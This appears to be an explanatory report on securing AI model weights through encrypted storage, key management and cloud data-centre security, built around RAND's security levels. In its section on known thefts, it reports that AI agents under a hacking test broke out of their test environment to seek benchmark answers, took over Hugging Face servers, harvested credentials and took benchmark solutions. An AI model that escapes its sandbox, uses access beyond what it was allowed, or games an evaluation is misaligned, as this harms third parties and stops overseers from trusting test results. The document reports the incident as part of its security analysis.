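# Weight encryption and physical security at cloud data centres as a baseline for protecting AI model weights

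## Model weights, their attackers and the entry-level standard

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and whoever holds them can run the model. Many frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, keep their weights secret. Labs usually start by encrypting the files that hold the weights and storing them in the guarded data centres of a large cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The American research organisation RAND put both measures on the lowest step of a five-step scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Together with the measures RAND adds on the second step, they form the baseline for protecting weights.

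### Why a copied file is enough

Training software saves the weights as files at intervals and again when training ends. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and a copy of a checkpoint works as well as the original.

Without the weights, an outsider who wants the same model has to repeat the training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights combine to turn an input into an output. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the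 weights.

The thief also escapes supervision. A lab that serves a model over the internet can see requests, refuse them and close accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, places many of the remaining safeguards in the weights themselves, which the thief now holds. The thief would be in the same position as users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the files. These users run the models on their own hardware and can remove the safety constraints, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, in which the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

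The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. A trillion weights fill two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits each. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently, so a thief may not need the whole file. Labs seldom publish these figures, but RAND put some frontier models at one terabyte or more in 2024 and expected them to grow. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually larger because it also holds the working state of the training algorithm, which a thief can discard.

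IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that draws on 21 security experts, treats the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and it is harder to move out unnoticed than a design document. This advantage depends on someone monitoring outgoing data, since a terabyte takes less than a quarter of an hour to transfer over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

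A lab also has many copies of its weights to protect. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, deployment for the lab's own staff, deployment to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. Training produces a series of checkpoints. Researchers copy the weights to fine-tune them, and each group of machines that answers users' requests loads its own copy. Backups add more. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data as an attack route and warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

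### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers classify data as at rest, in transit or in use. Weights are at rest when they are stored on a disk or in a cloud storage service, and in transit when they are crossing a network, for instance from storage to the servers that will run the model. They are in use when they are in the memory of processors that are computing with them.

The baseline encrypts weights in storage and in transit but leaves them readable in memory. Ordinary processors compute on readable numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights before the model can produce any output. A commercial service then keeps them loaded for as long as it runs. Confidential computing addresses this by processing data inside a hardware-isolated environment meant to be unreadable to the machine's administrators, but RAND introduces it only at Security Level 4. In mid-2024, RAND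 judged the technology promising but not yet ready for production.

### Who secures what in a rented data centre

A lab that rents from a cloud provider divides security work with it under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider handles the physical security of the building, the hardware, and the software that divides machines among customers. The customer decides who has an account, what each account may do, how the storage is configured and what code runs. For encryption, the provider supplies the tools, and the customer chooses the keys and which identities may use them. The exact division depends on the product. For example, the customer maintains the operating system on a rented bare server, while the provider maintains it for a managed storage service.

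A lab can thus keep its weights in a physically secure building and still leave them exposed to the internet. RAND cites real incidents, including a misconfigured Amazon storage container that exposed data on 123 million American households and an accident in which Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Neither exposure required physical access to a data centre. The split also means the lab must trust the provider operators, the employees who run the machines it rents.

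### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND based its scale on attackers' capabilities. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords, through bribery and tampered supplies, to armed break-ins and military takeover. Most of the vectors have precedents in real attacks on other targets, and some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer sells for $180.

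The experts scored how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). RAND used the scores to sort its defences, placing each measure against an attack at the lowest Security Level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks score 1 for the three weakest classes, so defences against them appear only at the two highest levels.

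| Level | Attackers it aims to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and experienced hackers running wholly untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional individual hackers, and capable groups in untargeted or lower-priority attacks |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
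| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND words its claims cautiously. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND considered SL5 out of reach when it published. The scores are rough averages of experts' opinions, and they describe a single attempt, so a lab that faces many attempts has worse odds of stopping them all. Nobody has tested the levels against real theft campaigns. RAND offers them as a calibration aid, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

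### What Levels 1 and 2 require

RAND's full lists for SL1 and SL2 also cover passwords, software updates, staff training and many other practices familiar to any well-run company. They include only a few measures for the weights themselves and the places that hold them, which are as follows.

| | SL1 | SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | At least 128-bit encryption | At least 256-bit encryption |
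| Decryption keys | No separate requirement | Authentication before use; all keys in a key management system |
| Transport | At least 128-bit encryption over untrusted networks such as the internet | No readable weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| Location | Mainly, though not necessarily only, with standard cloud providers | Only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, never on laptops or other local devices |
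| Data centre | Guards and other measures against unauthorised access to the servers | Guarded, with entry for authorised people only; restricted and logged visits |
| Records of access | Which account reached the weights, and when | All sensitive interactions, in a log that accepts new entries but no edits |

The bit counts refer to the strength of the encryption, which increases with key length. A key management system (KMS) is a service that stores keys, controls which identities can use them and logs each use. At SL1, RAND labels the encryption "best effort" and doesn't specify where to store the key, so a lab could technically comply while keeping the key in a file beside the weights. SL2 rules this out. It also prohibits keeping a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop, which SL1 allows.

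RAND notes that a lab storing its weights in the data centres of standard cloud providers automatically satisfies the SL2 guarding measure, so the physical requirement is easier to meet than it looks in the table. The lab does not have to produce evidence about a particular site, and it buys the required physical security along with its computing power.

RAND is more permissive about who can access the weights and how many copies can exist. Staff with access to the weights at SL2 must log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity, but they may include the full relevant development team. Several untracked copies may exist on the internal network if the lab either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. RAND also calls it critical, in its summary of SL2, to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which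 is slightly inconsistent with this allowance. SL3 is the first level at which RAND requires labs to stop employees from making extra copies at will.

SL2's largest omission is insiders, whom RAND deliberately left out of the threat model even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Apart from logging, SL2 places few controls on an employee with legitimate access to readable weights. This gap also helps outsiders, because an intruder who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions. SL2's defences against such an intruder apply mostly at login.

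The baseline may already be common in practice. A later RAND report, which extends the framework from weights to the research insights behind them, says that measures at the lower levels align closely with industry practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. This is an informed guess rather than an audit finding, and it concerns defences against opportunists. But IAPS names China and Russia as the sophisticated adversaries likely to find AI data centres tempting, and judges that the facilities now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. RAND places such attackers in OC4 and OC5, at least two classes above those SL2 aims to stop.

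### Known thefts and leaks

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it records other breaches at AI companies.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on Meta in March 2023 and on the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Stronger encryption at either company would not have prevented these leaks, since the recipients were entitled to the weights and already held them in readable form.

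A break-in in July 2026 came closer to theft. AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model with their safety guardrails switched off. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the agents broke out of the test environment to look for the answers, gained the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers, harvested cloud credentials and moved across internal systems. They took three partial sets of benchmark solutions from a private repository. An earlier account, The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but the company was still investigating whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data.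 Neither account reports stolen weights, but credentials that open a private dataset may also open a private model.

Distillation is often called theft too, although it involves no weight file. A developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, producing an imitation with different weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors. Encrypted storage and guarded buildings do not prevent it, because it uses only the model's ordinary output.

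Later that month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. Alper reported on the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and described the known cases of malicious actors stealing weights as few, a looser statement than that of Bengio and colleagues. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

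The thin public record of attacks is weak evidence that weights are safe. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also keep breaches private. When IAPS published its study, most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI had not notified the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government.

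## How stored weights are encrypted

Encryption turns a readable file, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. Storage systems use symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key encryption, which pairs a published key with a private one, is much slower, and engineers use it mainly to exchange keys and sign messages. A thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint without its key learns little more than the size of the file.

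### AES

Nearly all of these systems use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, according to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026). AES works on blocks of 128 bits, enough for eight 16-bit weights. It puts each block through 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them together (except in the last round) and combines the result with material derived from the key. Anyone with the key can reverse the rounds to decrypt the block.

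A commenter in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) reviewed the record of attacks on AES and found none that had succeeded against all of its rounds. The commenter also lists an attack that extracted a complete AES key from a server by measuring its response times. The flaw was in the software that ran AES, and current server processors have built-in AES instructions that avoid it.

### Key length and quantum computers

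A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching for a 256-bit key would take 2^128 times as long. These figures assume a randomly generated key. If software derives the key from a guessable password, an attacker can find the key by guessing the password.

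Quantum computers could shorten the search for a key. The best-known quantum attack on AES uses Grover's algorithm, which reduces the number of trials to roughly its square root (Sarah D., *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery*, talk from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 2024). A 128-bit key would then take about 2^64 trials, which sounds feasible, so many people advise doubling key lengths.

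But each trial is a full AES calculation on quantum hardware, and the trials have to run one after another. Dividing the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, estimates that breaking AES-128 this way would take about 4.3 × 10^23 times the computing resources needed to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method that quantum computers do threaten.

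NIST still approves symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of conventional strength. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, repeated this in March 2026 when he presented the agency's draft plan for the transition to quantum-resistant cryptography. The plan would deprecate vulnerable public-key methods, including RSA and elliptic curves, after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. According to a NIST FAQ quoted by Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, NIST expects AES-128 to "remain secure for decades to come". A lab preparing for quantum computers should therefore look first at any public-key step it uses to distribute keys.

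The increase from 128-bit keys at SL1 to 256-bit keys at SL2 makes little practical difference against these attackers, because none of them could try every possible key at either length. The longer key adds a margin of safety against unforeseen advances and takes little extra computation, since AES-256 needs only four more rounds per block than AES-128.

### XTS, the mode for disks

AES by itself encrypts only one 16-byte block at a time. To encrypt anything longer, software needs a mode of operation, which is a procedure for applying the cipher to many blocks. Encrypting every block separately in the same way would reveal patterns in the file, because identical blocks of plaintext would produce identical ciphertext.

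The usual mode for disks is XTS. Microsoft's BitLocker, the Linux tool Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives built to the industry's Opal specification all use it, according to Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*. A disk reads and writes data in sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes, and XTS makes the encryption of each block depend on its location. It uses two keys. The system encrypts the sector number with one key, then adjusts the result for the block's position within the sector. This gives a 128-bit value, the tweak. The system combines the plaintext with the tweak, encrypts it with the other key, and combines it with the tweak again:

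C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext block, T the tweak, E the AES encryption and C the ciphertext. XOR (⊕) adds two strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding the same string twice cancels it out.

XTS uses two keys, which makes product labels confusing. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010), NIST's standard for XTS, gives the total key size as 256 bits for XTS with AES-128 and 512 bits for XTS with AES-256. A drive advertised with a 256-bit XTS key may therefore use AES-128, which satisfies SL1 but not SL2.

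XTS ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so the encryption fits underneath an existing file system without changing its layout. This leaves no room for data that would reveal tampering, and Dworkin specifies that XTS provides confidentiality without authentication. If someone alters a block of ciphertext, the disk decrypts it to 16 bytes of noise and reports no error. In a checkpoint, that would scramble eight weights. An attacker with an older copy of the disk could also restore an old block to its original position, where it would decrypt normally. An attacker could use either method to sabotage the model, but not to read the weights.

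Standards bodies are now limiting how much data one pair of XTS keys may protect. A 2025 draft from the engineering association IEEE, which defines XTS, required a limit between 1 and 256 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The limit is meant to reduce the chance that two blocks enter the cipher with the same value. If they did, an attacker who could overwrite one block and observe the ciphertext could make the other decrypt to data of their choice. Brož and Sedláček put the probability of this match at about 2^-40, or one in a trillion, for 256 tebibytes. They add that the limit does not improve security when the attacker has only stolen a device. *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (NIST, 2026) announced a draft revision of NIST's own standard. The draft covers these limits and is open for comment until 16 October 2026.

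### GCM, the mode for files and objects

A file can grow by a few bytes without causing trouble, so software that encrypts files usually uses Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which adds a tag that reveals tampering. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies GCM in an earlier volume of the same NIST series. Besides the key, GCM needs a nonce, a number that the software uses only once with that key. It is normally 96 bits long and does not have to be secret, so software can store it beside the ciphertext. Encryption and decryption then work as follows:

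1. The software attaches a 32-bit counter to the nonce and encrypts the two together with AES. The result is 16 bytes that look random.
2. It XORs these bytes with the first 16 bytes of plaintext to produce ciphertext, then raises the counter by one and repeats the process for the next block.
3. It condenses all the ciphertext into a single block, using a secret value derived from the key, and encrypts that block to make the tag.
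4. When someone later reads the file, the software recalculates the tag. If it differs from the stored one, the software returns an error instead of the plaintext.

Without the authentication tag, an attacker could make precise changes to the data without the key, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. In the common 16-bit formats, one bit of each weight gives its sign, so an attacker who knew the layout of the file could reverse the sign of selected weights.

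The tag can be up to 128 bits long. An attacker can raise the odds of a successful forgery by using longer messages, and Dworkin puts the probability at about n/2^t for a message of n blocks and a tag of t bits. For the longest permitted message, which has about 2^32 blocks, the probability is 2^-96 with a 128-bit tag and close to 1 with a 32-bit tag. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST said it would drop tags shorter than 96 bits from the next version of the standard, and proposed an additional, wider form of GCM that works on 256-bit blocks. NIST had not yet drafted the revised text.

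GCM does not protect against someone who has the key, since that person can produce a valid tag for any data. An intruder who controls the lab's encryption software can alter the weights before the software calculates the tag.

### Encrypting a two-terabyte checkpoint

A 2 TB checkpoint, the size of a trillion weights at 16 bits each, is too large for a single GCM operation. The 32-bit counter has 2^32 values, of which GCM uses one to make the tag and leaves one unused. Each of the others covers a 16-byte block, so one operation can encrypt at most 68,719,476,704 bytes, just under 64 gibibytes (GiB). The software therefore has to split the checkpoint into at least 30 separately encrypted pieces.

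Each piece needs its own nonce. Suppose a program encrypts pieces P1 and P2 with the same key and the same nonce. AES then generates the same random-looking bytes, S, for both:

C1 = P1 ⊕ S
C2 = P2 ⊕ S
C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2

A thief who XORs the two ciphertexts removes the keystream S without needing the key. If the thief already knows one of the pieces, they can then recover the other. This could happen if a lab built its model on an openly published one and left some of the layers unchanged. Reusing a nonce also tends to expose the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which allows the attacker to forge them. Dworkin considers unique nonces almost as important as keeping the key secret.

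One program encrypting 30 pieces can number them and use the numbers as nonces. In a training cluster, however, many machines may write parts of the same checkpoint at the same time. If they share a key and all start counting from zero, they will use the same nonces. Dworkin suggests reserving 32 bits of the nonce for an identifier unique to each device and using the remaining 64 bits for a counter.

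Restarts cause a similar problem, because a machine that loses its count in a power failure may begin again from an old value. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware failures in the largest AI data centres occur daily and sometimes hourly. A lab therefore has to make sure its encryption software can handle restarts in the middle of a training run.

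The software can also choose nonces at random. NIST then limits each key to 2^32 encryption operations, which keeps the chance of a repeated nonce below 2^-32. Thirty pieces per checkpoint would never come near the limit, but smaller pieces are more practical because a server should check a piece's tag before using any of its contents. With pieces of one mebibyte (about a million bytes), a 2 TB checkpoint needs about 1.9 million operations, and a single key reaches the limit after roughly 2,250 checkpoints. Labs can avoid reaching it by generating a new data key (the key that encrypts the weight files) for every checkpoint.

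The IRTF, a research body that works alongside the internet's standards organisation, recommends considering AES-GCM-SIV, a variant of GCM, where unique nonces are hard to guarantee. If a nonce repeats, this variant reveals only whether the two inputs were identical. It encrypts at about two-thirds of GCM's speed because it has to process the data twice, but its decryption speed is within 5% of GCM's.

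Splitting a file also means that an intruder could swap two pieces, or insert one from an older checkpoint encrypted with the same key, and every piece would still pass its own tag check. GCM lets the software include additional data that the tag protects but the cipher leaves readable. If the software records the checkpoint's name, the piece's number and the total number of pieces there, and compares them with the expected values when it reads the file, it will detect either change.

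### The layers at which encryption can happen

According to Guo and Tomlinson, AI data centres combine disks inside the servers, block storage (which behaves like a disk attached over the network), file storage and object storage. Object storage holds each item as a unit with an identifier and a description, and programs save or fetch items with simple requests. It is relatively cheap for very large amounts of data, so it is well suited to storing checkpoints.

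A lab or its provider can encrypt the weights at any of four layers. The layer determines which systems still handle plaintext, and therefore which losses the encryption protects against.

| Layer | Where the plaintext remains available | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | The server that uses the drive | Theft or careless disposal of the drive |
| Disk volume | The operating system of the server that has unlocked it; for a provider's virtual disk, also the provider's host machine | Theft of the drive, or of a raw copy of the volume |
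| Provider's object storage | The storage service, and every account that has permission to read the object | Theft of the provider's drives, or direct reading of the disks beneath the service |
| Lab's own software before upload | The lab's servers | All of these, plus a misconfigured storage container or an intrusion into the storage service |

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data before writing it to the disk or memory chips. Brož and Sedláček cite the Opal specification's aim of protecting data after the drive has left its owner's control and lost power. But while the drive is running and unlocked, it returns plaintext to any program the server allows to read it, including an intruder's.

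With volume encryption, software encrypts the data instead of the drive, or the provider's host machine does so in the case of a virtual disk. This helps protect against someone who copies the raw volume without touching the hardware. But once a server has unlocked the volume, its programs can read the files as usual, so an attacker who logs in as a user with access to the checkpoint can copy it unencrypted.

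With object storage, the lab normally sends plaintext to the provider through an encrypted connection. The storage service encrypts the object before saving it and decrypts it for each read request it accepts. Account permissions therefore provide most of the protection. If a lab mistakenly makes a container public and relies on the provider's default encryption, the service will decrypt the weights for anyone who requests them. Encryption of this kind would not have protected the misconfigured Amazon container in RAND's example.

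If a lab encrypts its weights before uploading them, the storage service holds only ciphertext. An exposed container or a stolen storage password then yields no readable weights unless the attacker also obtains the key. The lab has to handle nonces and authentication tags correctly itself, and if it loses the key, it loses the checkpoint. This method protects weights only in storage, so a lab that trains in the cloud still has readable weights on the provider's machines.

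The four layers can work together, and it makes sense to use more than one. For example, software encryption protects the checkpoint in the storage service, while an encrypted drive protects any data the software leaves behind on the server.

### What cloud providers encrypt by default

The large cloud providers now encrypt stored data by default. Amazon has applied AES-256 to every new object in S3, its object storage service, since January 2023. Google encrypts all customer content it stores. Microsoft encrypts everything in Azure Storage with 256-bit AES, and customers cannot turn this off. A lab that stores its checkpoints in any of these services gets the cipher strength SL2 requires, although SL2 also has requirements for the keys.

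The defaults are less uniform for disks. Google and Microsoft encrypt their persistent virtual disks automatically. On Amazon's equivalent, Elastic Block Store, customers have traditionally had to turn on encryption for each volume or set it as the default for a region. For temporary disks inside the rented server, Amazon encrypts its NVMe instance storage, a fast type of local disk, in hardware and destroys the key when the customer stops the machine. On many types of Microsoft Azure machine, customers have had to enable a separate setting to encrypt the temporary disk.

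Default encryption at a provider mostly removes the risk from lost or stolen drives, but it does not reduce the number of accounts that can read a checkpoint.

### Speed, and the copies that stay readable

Encryption adds little delay on modern hardware, so speed is a weak reason for leaving checkpoints unencrypted. GCM can process many blocks in parallel, and a single processor core with AES instructions can typically encrypt a few gigabytes a second. At four gigabytes a second, one core would take a little over eight minutes to encrypt a 2 TB checkpoint, and 32 cores would take about 16 seconds. Sending the same file over a ten-gigabit connection takes almost 27 minutes. These are rough figures, and the actual delay depends on the storage system and on how much processor time the training job can spare.

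Keeping track of every copy is harder. Training jobs save checkpoints often because failures are frequent, and they commonly write each checkpoint to a fast local disk before uploading it to object storage. If the lab encrypts checkpoints only at upload, the local copy remains in plaintext. Deleting that copy usually removes only the reference to the file, and the data can stay on the disk until new data overwrites it.

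Servers that run the model download an encrypted checkpoint, decrypt it and may keep the decrypted copy in a local cache so that they can restart quickly. Researchers can create more files when they convert weights to smaller number formats or split them among machines. An operating system that runs short of memory may move some of the memory's contents to disk, and a program that crashes may save a copy of its memory for engineers to examine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears the memory of an accelerator, a specialised processor that runs AI models, after a job, the next customer on the same hardware may be able to read what remains.

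Whether a backup of the weights is encrypted depends on where the backup software reads them. If it copies the raw volume beneath the encryption, it copies ciphertext. If it runs on the server and reads files normally, it receives plaintext and stores it that way unless it encrypts the backup itself. A lab can therefore encrypt the weights correctly in its main checkpoint store and still have a complete, readable copy in its backups.

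## How decryption keys are kept and released

When a lab encrypts a two-terabyte checkpoint, the secret it has to protect shrinks to a 32-byte data key. The lab must keep this key from thieves for as long as it keeps the file, but supply it promptly whenever a server loads the model. Cloud providers handle this with envelope encryption, which encrypts the data key under an outer key that stays inside a key management system (KMS).

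### One checkpoint, from training to serving

Google and Microsoft use the same basic design as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose version appears in AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, a page of its technical documentation. For a lab that encrypts its own checkpoints, the process works as follows:

1. The training job asks the KMS for a data key and names the outer key that should protect it. The job identifies itself with credentials from the lab's cloud account.
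2. The KMS generates a random 256-bit data key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted under the outer key.
3. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the readable data key, then erases that key from memory.
4. The job uploads the encrypted checkpoint and stores the encrypted data key beside it. The KMS keeps no copy of the data key.
5. Later, a server that will run the model downloads both items. It sends the encrypted data key to the KMS and asks for it in readable form.
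6. The KMS authenticates the server, checks whether the outer key's policy lets that identity decrypt, and logs the request.
7. If the policy allows it, the KMS decrypts the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection.
8. The server decrypts the checkpoint into memory and erases the data key.

The weights never go to the KMS, which accepts at most 4 kilobytes of data per request. The encrypted data key can be stored safely next to the file because nobody can use it unless the KMS decrypts it for them. But whoever completes step 7 can decrypt any copy of that checkpoint, on any machine, without contacting the KMS again. The log records only the one request, not what happened to the weights afterwards.

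The lab can also attach a label to the data key, such as the model's name and the checkpoint number. AWS calls this an encryption context, and its KMS decrypts the key only if the request repeats the label exactly. The label isn't secret, so it won't stop an attacker who knows it. It mainly helps prevent mix-ups and shows in the log which checkpoint someone opened.

If the lab leaves encryption to the provider's object storage, the storage service carries out these steps itself. According to AWS, the service gets the data key from the KMS only if the user requesting the file has permission to decrypt it. Amazon's S3 can also reuse a key across a whole storage container to reduce the number of KMS requests. The KMS log then identifies the container but not the individual checkpoint, so the lab also needs the storage service's access log.

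### What a hardware security module adds

A KMS can keep its outer keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. An intruder who gains permission to use a key in the HSM can request decryptions only while that permission lasts, and the KMS logs each request. If the keys were kept in ordinary files, an intruder who reached the server could copy them and decrypt data elsewhere without leaving any further trace in the log.

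An HSM has little storage, so AWS keeps its customers' outer keys on ordinary disks, encrypted under another key that it calls the domain key. The domain key exists only in the memory of the HSMs, which normally replace it every day. It encrypts the outer key, which encrypts the data key, which encrypts the checkpoint's weights. Only the data key leaves the HSMs in readable form, because the servers need it to decrypt the weights.

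Buyers usually judge HSMs by their certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issue the certificate. The laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, authenticates its operators, controls how keys enter and leave, protects its own firmware and tests itself for faults. It also examines the physical casing. The standard has four levels:

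| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong casing, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

AWS says that Level 3 HSMs protect every key in its standard KMS, but elsewhere in the same set of answers it describes them as validated "or in the process of being validated". A lab that needs proof can look up the public certificate. NIST scheduled certificates for the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to its historical list in September 2026, so product pages that cite only that version are worth checking.

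The certificate covers the HSM, which is only part of the service. In AWS's KMS, separate servers authenticate each caller and check the lab's access policy before they pass the request to an HSM, which relies on them to reject unauthorised callers. AWS says that changes to the software on these servers and to the HSM firmware need more than one person's approval, and that an independent group within Amazon and an outside laboratory review this process. Neither the certificate nor these reviews covers the lab's policy, so a certified HSM will still decrypt for the wrong person if that policy lets them use the key.

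Labs don't automatically get an HSM at every provider. Google's KMS offers both software-protected and HSM-protected keys. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault offers HSM protection only in its Premium tier, and Microsoft sells a separate product, Managed HSM, for customers who want their own HSM capacity.

### The 2024 guidance from NSA and its partners

Government security agencies also recommend HSMs for protecting model weights. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), tells organisations to encrypt stored weights, outputs and logs, and to keep the encryption keys in an HSM for decryption on demand. The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

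The agencies also recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each model release and keeping its key in a vault or HSM, so that nobody can get both the key and the encrypted model from the same place. Envelope encryption fits this advice because the data key stored beside the checkpoint is itself encrypted, and the outer key that decrypts it is kept elsewhere.

NSA suggests isolating weights in a protected vault, in a highly restricted network zone "or using an HSM" (hardware security module). HSMs are built to hold keys, not terabytes of weights, so this probably means that the HSM should hold the key to the weights.

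The guidance goes a little further than RAND's SL2, which requires a key management system but not an HSM. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights includes hardware-based encryption, but neither that table nor the agencies' guidance specifies who should hold the keys. The agencies wrote for organisations that run models developed by someone else, especially on their own premises or in private clouds. A frontier lab using a public cloud can follow the same advice, but the agencies did not set it as a standard for labs.

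NSA has since released guidance on AI supply chain risks, covering training data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The new guidance overlaps in subject with the 2024 document but does not directly update its advice on keys.

### Four ways to hold the outer key

Labs can let the provider manage the outer key, control it themselves in the provider's key management service, keep it in a dedicated hardware security module, or hold it outside the provider. The choice affects who can approve decryption and whom a court could force to hand over readable weights.

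| Arrangement | Who can authorise decryption | Whom a court could compel | What fails if the key service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider owns the key | The provider's storage service, for anyone allowed to read the file | The provider or the lab | New reads that need the key; only the provider can fix it |
| Lab controls the key in the provider's KMS | Identities allowed by the lab's policy | The lab, and possibly the provider | New loads; only the provider can fix it |
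| Lab controls a dedicated HSM at the provider | Identities allowed by the lab's policy, while the HSM is connected | The lab, and possibly the provider | New loads, if either the KMS or the lab's HSMs are down |
| Lab holds the key outside the provider | Identities allowed by the lab's policy and accepted by its external key manager | The lab, or the company hosting its key manager | New loads, if the KMS, the key manager or the link between them is down |

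The column on courts should be read with some caution. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if it keeps the data abroad. This clearly covers a file that the provider can decrypt itself. How far a court could make a provider override a customer's key policy is less clear and may differ between countries. None of the arrangements shields a lab from an order addressed to the lab itself.

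Provider-owned keys are usually the default. They cost nothing and need no attention, but AWS says customers cannot change the keys' policies, delete the keys or see logs of their use. With these keys, anyone who has permission to read a checkpoint can get it in plaintext. AWS considers them a good choice unless a customer needs to audit or control the key, and a lab protecting weights needs to do both.

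When the lab controls the key in the provider's KMS, it writes the policy, sees the logs and can disable the key. The provider still stores the key and runs the HSMs. AWS says it designed the service so that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a key in readable form or use it without the customer's permission. The lab has to trust that design, although outside audits provide some evidence for it.

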